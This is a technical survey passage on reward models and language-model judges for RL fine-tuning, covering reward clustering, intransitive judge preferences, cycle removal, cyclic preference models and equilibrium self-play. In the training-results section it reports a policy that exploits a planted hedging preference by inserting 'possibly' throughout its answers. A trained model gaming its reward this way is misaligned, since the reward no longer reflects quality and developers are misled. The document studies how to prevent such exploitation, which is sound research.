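RewardBench 2 includes a section called Ties, for which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns more if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on these prompts, treating all the right answers to a prompt as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad. They counted gaps of up to 10% of the spread within each prompt as ties. The table gives percentages before and after clustering:

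| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for every model, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. The benchmark's own score fell for every model, mainly because a model gets no accuracy credit for a prompt if it ties even one right answer with a wrong one. Skywork V1 fully separated right from wrong answers on 99.0% of prompts before clustering and 74.5% after.

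Viswanathan and colleagues object that the benchmark does not penalise large score gaps between right answers as long as the gap to the wrong ones is larger, even though training acts on all of these gaps. But a tie between a right and a wrong answer also harms training, because the policy gets the same reward for both. The average gives the two errors equal weight, so it doesn't show which is worse.

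Cruder cut-offs did worse. Dividing each group at its median score raised specificity to about 60% but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%, and the average of the two was lower than for the original scores in all four models. Averaging the dropout scores without clustering didn't help either.

It is unclear how much dropout contributes to the clustered results. For Skywork V1, changing the number of dropout runs from 3 to 12 had almost no effect. But specificity with the standard four runs was 43.6% in that test and 52.5% in the main results, and Viswanathan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

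### Results from training

The researchers built a minor preference for hedging into a reward model to test whether clustering stops a policy from exploiting that preference. They sorted Llama 3.1 8B's responses to program-checkable instructions by whether they were correct and whether they hedged with words like "possibly" and "maybe". In 80% of the training pairs, a correct response beat an incorrect one in the same style. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct and the hedged one won.

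A policy trained on the resulting scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. When given a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, it eventually added "possibly" throughout its answer. A policy trained on clustered rewards settled on "casino", hedged much less, and kept its ability to follow instructions. Limiting extreme scores worked well when hedging made up 10% of the pairs but failed badly at 20%.

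The labels in this experiment did favour hedging, and the researchers decided that this preference shouldn't count. The algorithm has no access to that decision. If the 20% of pairs had rewarded clear writing, clustering might have suppressed that preference too. The experiment is good evidence that clustering weakens small preferences, but a developer still has to know which ones are unwanted.

The main experiment used real reward models and no built-in bias. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them ordinary chat requests and half taken from instruction-following and maths datasets. They used the four reward models from the table, two strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, and three runs of each combination. Testing the policies on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering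 was better by their one-standard-deviation criterion in ten and worse in none. On MATH, a set of competition problems that the original model solved 47.2% of the time, the average percentages were:

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw → clustered | Strong penalty, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
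| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The largest gains came from limiting damage. Raw ArmoRM scores ruined the policy in some runs, and clustering prevented much of the loss but still left the model below its starting point. The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 came from one run in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question, a failure that raw rewards also sometimes caused. The fall didn't meet the criterion for a loss because that run raised the standard deviation to 28 points.

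Ten clear gains and no clear losses are unlikely to be luck, but the 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because each policy was tested on three benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge using only one base model and one training algorithm. They didn't test GRPO without the division, so we don't know how much clustering adds to that simpler remedy.

### When quality has no natural classes

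The theory depends on utility coming in whole-number classes. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that people can perceive only a limited range of differences. But a limit on perception produces a threshold, which doesn't sort options into classes. Luce's coffee drinker can't taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube of sugar, yet no cup marks where one class ends and the next begins.

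Classes can't match the judge's ties among A, B and C, for the same reason a single score couldn't. Any division into classes must either separate two options the judge can't tell apart or put two that it can in the same class.

We can estimate how often this happens if quality is spread evenly over a wide range and the score measures it perfectly. Suppose each class is as wide as the judge's threshold δ, so that no class contains a difference the judge can detect. Two responses whose quality differs by g, where g is less than δ, fall on opposite sides of a cut-off with probability g/δ. On average, the classes separate half of the pairs that the judge would call ties. Making the classes twice as wide reduces this to a quarter, but it also puts both responses in the same class for a quarter of the pairs that differ by between δ and 2δ, which the judge can tell apart.

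A tolerance of δ would match all the judge's verdicts in this case. This reverses the earlier result, in which cut-offs were perfect and tolerances could average at most 5/6. But a tolerance produces verdicts on pairs, and GRPO needs a single reward for each response. Developers who want to keep intransitive ties could use them in tie-aware training on pairs.

Reward clustering does better than fixed classes because it merges the closest responses first, so its cuts tend to fall in the widest gaps. If all the scores in a group are close enough, it makes no cut. With only eight responses per prompt, it will seldom separate two that are nearly identical. It works poorly on evenly spaced scores, like the six in the earlier example, because no gap is wider than the others.

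Losing real differences may be the larger problem. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to draw boxes around objects in photographs. When the test standard was loose, rewarding any box that overlapped the correct one by more than a set amount worked as well as rewarding the exact amount of overlap. It did worse at stricter standards, and giving the model more attempts per photograph didn't make up for the lost detail. Coarse rewards also leave more groups of responses with no training signal, because when all the responses in a group get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of such groups rose from about 40% to 69% during training with right-or-wrong rewards, as accuracy stopped improving.

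The evidence that clustering helps comes from tests where answers most plausibly fall into distinct classes. A rainbow colour or a maths answer is right or wrong, and the instruction-following test uses rules that a program can verify. Half of the training prompts were ordinary chat requests, but the three benchmarks don't measure whether answers to such requests improved. For a graded quality like good writing, the evidence is better for dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Dropping it raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts by 7 points. This change keeps small reward differences but gives them less weight.

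## Cycles in language-model judges and pairwise preference models

Clustering and normalisation both start from a score for each response. Some developers instead train directly on a judge that compares two responses at a time. This avoids forcing the judge's preferences onto one scale, but loses the protection against money pumps that a fixed score provides.

If each response has a fixed score, the score differences sum to zero around any loop. A pairwise judge gives a separate number for each pair, such as the log-odds that one response beats the other, and these numbers need not sum to zero. Suppose a judge picks B over A, C over B and A over C, each 75% of the time. The log-odds are 1.10 for each swap, so an agent willing to pay that much per swap would pay up to 3.3 in total to go from A to B to C and back to A. A policy trained against this judge could go round the same loop without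 any payments, with each version beating the one before.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

For a judge that doesn't always give the same answer, researchers define transitivity in terms of win rates. Suppose X beats Y and Y beats Z, each more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires X to beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that X beat Z at least half the time.

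If X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, the weak condition requires X to beat Z at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 70%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 84.5%. Any model in which the win rate rises with the gap between two scores satisfies the strong condition, because the gap between X and Z is larger than the gap between X and Y or between Y and Z.

A discrimination threshold doesn't violate the strong condition either. If the judge flips a coin for ties, the better option wins 50% of the time when the gap in value is below the threshold and 100% of the time when it is above, so its win rate never falls as the gap grows. Among three options sorted by value, the gap between the first and the last is at least as large as the other two gaps, so the first beats the last at least as often as the better option wins in either of the other pairs. The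 same is true if the judge's impressions fluctuate, provided that the fluctuations and the threshold are the same for every option.

Some papers apply the condition whenever the first two win rates are "at least" one half. Under that wording, the judge in the running example would fail, because A wins half its comparisons with B and B wins half its comparisons with C, but A never beats C. A fair test has to exclude exact ties or sort the options first.

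The table compares four judges:

| Judge | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1, with values 1.2, 0.6 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | holds | holds |
| Ranks X, Y, Z 70% of the time and Y, Z, X 30% | 70% | 100% | 70% | fails | holds |
| One scale, but X's advantage over Z is hard to see | 90% | 70% | 60% | fails | holds |
| The employer's rule for job applicants | 100% | 100% | 0% | fails | fails |

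A constant threshold on a single scale cannot fully explain a violation of the strong condition. The judge may be switching between orderings or using several criteria. It may also have one consistent scale, but some pairs may be harder for it to compare than others, as in Xing's model of limited attention. Only the employer's preferences form a cycle.

A threshold can still contribute to a cycle if a language model has to choose and breaks ties by a second quality such as length, as the employer did with experience.

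### Testing language models for a single ordering

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied the strong condition to seven open-weight models. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers repeated every comparison with four versions of the prompt and with the items in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters.

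They sorted each set of three items by average win rate and calculated the shortfall

max(P(X over Y), P(Y over Z)) − P(X over Z)

counting negative values as zero. The second judge in the table has a shortfall of 0.3. Since chance alone produces some shortfall, they also simulated judges with a single ordering. They fitted a rising curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between two items' average win rates, then used it to generate 1,000 artificial datasets.

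The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. This also held within each combination of prompt and order, so neither explains it. Most of the excess shortfalls were between 1 and 9 percentage points, but Qwen 3.6 35B's on city populations was only 0.02 points. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

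Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent. Their mixture model gives every ordering k a weight πₖ, its own scores rₖ, and a probability αₖ of picking at random:

P(x beats y) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(x) − rₖ(y))]

They allowed up to five orderings and summarised the weights as an effective number, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge well:

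| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

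Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. Human answers to the moral dilemmas had an effective number of 2.57 orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, prioritizes doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the first. On factual questions, the orderings look more like persistent mistakes. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks it third in two orderings and 41st in the main one.

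To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The evidence against a single ordering with equal noise is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of orderings. The highest counts are close to the limit of five, and in simulations the fitting method was less accurate when there were five true components. Models with higher counts also don't always have larger violations. On half-lives, OLMo 3 has one component and a typical excess shortfall of 7.7 points, while GPT-OSS has two components and an excess of only 1.9. Something other than switching must explain OLMo's shortfall, plausibly uneven difficulty. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that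 their method can't separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

A stricter test could distinguish switching from true cycles. The condition that Regenwetter and colleagues used for human choices can be rewritten as

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

The mixture model above always satisfies this condition, so a judge whose three win rates around a loop are all above two thirds can't simply be switching between rankings.

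### Why portfolio choices rarely cycled

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found much more consistent choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. For the seven open-weight models, they read the log-odds of the two letters directly, and for the five proprietary models they mostly relied on repeated answers. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

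The transitivity score is how often a model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random choices would score about 50%. Four models scored 100%, and seven others scored between 95.7% and 99.4%. The lowest score in the paper's table is 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the text gives the minimum as 95.7%.

A formula that values a portfolio at μ − βR explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds. Here μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and β measures dislike of risk, with a separate value for each model.

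The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Buchanan and Foster check only the direction of each preference, which tests weak stochastic transitivity. A judge with win rates of 70%, 100% and 70%, as in the table of four judges, would pass their test and fail the one that Chawla and colleagues used. Gemma 4 31B, which both studies tested, scored 96.8% on portfolios but violated the strong condition in all four of the other tasks.

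The tasks also matter, because the portfolio prompts state both relevant numbers and a model can apply the same trade-off every time. A model comparing two jokes or two lives has no such formula and may attend to different features in different pairs. The results from Chawla and colleagues also varied by task when the method stayed the same. Qwen 3.6, for example, was almost perfectly consistent on city populations. Neither study ran the other's test on its own data, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from each cause. A harder test of portfolio choices would space the options like Tversky's gambles, with neighbours that differ only slightly in risk.

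Buchanan and Foster also found that forced choices between identical portfolios are often far from 50/50. Qwen 3 14B put almost all its probability on one position. Averaging over both orders restores the tie, but a developer who shows each pair only once would record a confident preference between two copies of the same option. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two in every model, so the strength of a preference depended on the other options offered even when its direction was stable.

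### Judges that rank other models

Developers often use language models to rank other models, which requires the judge to evaluate long answers with no stated values. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results.

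With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models' answers were intransitive for 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every case, close to the 25% that random picks would give. The order in which the answers were presented affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of prompts.

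GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive verdicts even on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences, so position bias doesn't explain all of the intransitivity. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality. This fits the lexicographic pattern, but their data don't show which criteria it uses. Letting the judge declare ties made both position bias and intransitivity worse. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity.

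Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles. But they didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, which matters for leaderboards that compare every model with one baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% against each other, so under Bradley–Terry they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

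They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A version that needs fewer comparisons performed almost as well. It picks each new model's opponents by a kind of binary search, so the number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

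### Removing cycles before training

A few cycles can average out on a leaderboard, but a training algorithm acts on a handful of responses to one prompt. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language-model judge's verdicts on such a group contain a cycle. On RewardBench 2, with four responses to each prompt, the rate averaged 4.9% across several recent judges and reached 6.7% for Qwen3-32B. Both rates are far below the 62.5% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

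The method treats each verdict as an arrow from winner to loser and leaves out ties. It then removes the fewest arrows needed to eliminate every cycle, and gives each response a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. GRPO uses these rewards as usual.

Suppose a judge ranks four responses W, X, Y and Z from best to worst, but makes one mistake and picks Z over W. W and X then each have two wins and one loss, and Y and Z each have one win and two losses. Every cycle includes the mistaken verdict, so the method removes it. The rewards for W, X, Y and Z become 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the judge's ranking.

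When three responses form a simple loop, the method has less basis for choosing which verdict to remove. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, removing any one of the three verdicts eliminates the cycle. If the method removes the last one, A gets a reward of 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1, although nothing in the verdicts favours A. Without removal, all three would have one win and one loss, and so the same reward. Raw win counts already give each response a single score, and in this case they summarise the verdicts better.

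Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts with several kinds of reward. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the model scored 49.0 before training, 51.4 with raw win rates as the reward, 51.8 with Elo ratings and 52.7 with cycles removed. In another comparison, which used a different judge prompt, raw win rates scored 51.2, removing cycles at random scored 51.6, and removing them by discarding the fewest verdicts scored 52.7. With Qwen3-8B and another training algorithm, removing cycles gained 0.5 points over raw win rates but scored slightly lower on a writing benchmark. Each figure is the highest score at any point in two training runs, which makes differences this small hard to interpret.

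Judge prompts with higher accuracy also produced more cycles. Across four prompts, accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 85.7% and the cycle rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, with a correlation of 0.98. Ties may explain part of this, because a tie can't contribute to a cycle but counts as an error when one response is known to be better. A judge that called every pair a tie would have no cycles and an accuracy of zero, so a low cycle rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

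### Models that can represent a cycle

Other researchers try to learn the cycles. A judge that reads two responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, processes each response only once and gives it a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, x has the vector (x₁, x₂), and the log-odds that x beats y are

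s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping x and y reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. Presentation order therefore can't affect the result, and every response ties with itself. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x₁ − y₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

To represent a cycle, we can place three responses at equal distances around a circle:

| Response | Vector | Beats | Log-odds | Win rate |
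|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 | 70% |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 70% |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 | 70% |

Longer vectors would make the preferences stronger. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k coordinates can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of log-odds among k responses. In their tests on artificial cyclic preferences, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

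Two coordinates aren't enough if a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C. Each response beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so all three would have to lie within the same half-circle. But within a half-circle, preferences follow the angle and can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that four coordinates can represent some cycles with a dominant response above them, but that no fixed number of coordinates can do this for every cycle.

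Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding an ordinary score:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic term

The cyclic term has the same form as in the General Preference Model. If its vectors have length 1, as in the table, it lies between −1 and 1. So if D has a score of 2 and the others have 0, D beats each of them at least 73% of the time, whatever D's vector is.

The sum resembles the Hodge decomposition, but its trained terms don't separate ranking from cycles as fully. The cyclic term contains no overall ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" term also contributed to the ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The size of that term therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

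On RewardBench 2, the best hybrid model based on Gemma 2B averaged 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better of two General Preference Models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties section, where the hybrid beat Bradley–Terry by 2 points with Gemma and 1 point with Llama, but that section has only 102 prompts, so the gains amount to two prompts and one prompt respectively. The benchmark's labels only rank right answers above wrong ones and contain no cycles, so its results can show that the hybrid is a slightly better reward model, but not that it is better because it represents cycles.

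### Training towards an equilibrium

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response for a policy to learn. Several training methods instead treat the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that the judge prefers. They look for a policy π that maximises its win rate against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

A policy that solves this is a Nash equilibrium strategy. It wins at least half the time against any other policy.

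Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, 65%, so Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would rank it first. A policy trained to maximise those scores would always choose A and lose 60% of the time to a policy that always chose C. The equilibrium policy chooses A two sevenths of the time, B one seventh and C four sevenths, and wins half its comparisons against each of the three.

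Self-play methods approach the equilibrium by comparing the policy's responses with one another. In the version that Huang and colleagues build on, each response y becomes more or less likely according to its win rate against the current policy:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π))

where η is the step size. The guarantee of convergence applies to the average of all the policies during training. The latest policy may keep circling.

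When a threshold judge produces ties, equilibrium training can lead to a different policy from score-based training. In the running example, C always beats A, and the judge flips a coin for the other two pairs. A policy that maximises the fitted score would always choose C. Always choosing C is also an equilibrium strategy, but so is always choosing B, because B wins half its comparisons against everything. If self-play starts with equal probabilities and takes small steps, B's win rate always equals the policy's average, so B's probability stays at about one third while C takes over A's share. Once A is gone, B and C tie, so the policy keeps choosing B about a third of the time.

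This loss is limited because an equilibrium policy never chooses a response more than δ below the best. It must win half its comparisons with the best response, so it can use only responses that tie with that one. But unlike the fitted score, the policy doesn't use what comparisons with A showed about the difference between B and C.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of preference model. In round t, they gave the cyclic term a weight of 1 − 1/√t and the ordinary score a weight of 1 + 1/√t. With Gemma 2B as the preference model, the policy reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard after three rounds. Self-play reached 42.1% with a General Preference Model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry scores. On AlpacaEval, changing the weights each round gave a win rate 1.75 points higher than keeping the hybrid model's weights fixed. But the cyclic term had no weight in the first round and only 0.42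 in the third, so the extra gain came from emphasising the ordinary score and is weak support for the value of learning cycles.

Whether to represent or remove a cycle should depend on its cause. If the cycle comes from position bias or random errors, a preference model that represents it learns the judge's mistakes, and an equilibrium policy will include worse responses because of them. In that case, presenting each pair in both orders and repeating close comparisons is a better first step than representing or removing the cycle. If the judge weighs accuracy in one pair and length in another, the developer can decide how much each should count and change the judge's instructions.

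Representing the cycle makes most sense when it results from disagreement between people. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, three annotators each had a different favourite among A, B and C. Removing the majority's preference for C over A puts A first, which arbitrarily favours one annotator. The equilibrium policy chooses each option a third of the time, so every annotator gets their favourite equally often. But if the developer knows who gave which labels, a separate score for each annotator would let the policy give each of them their favourite every time.
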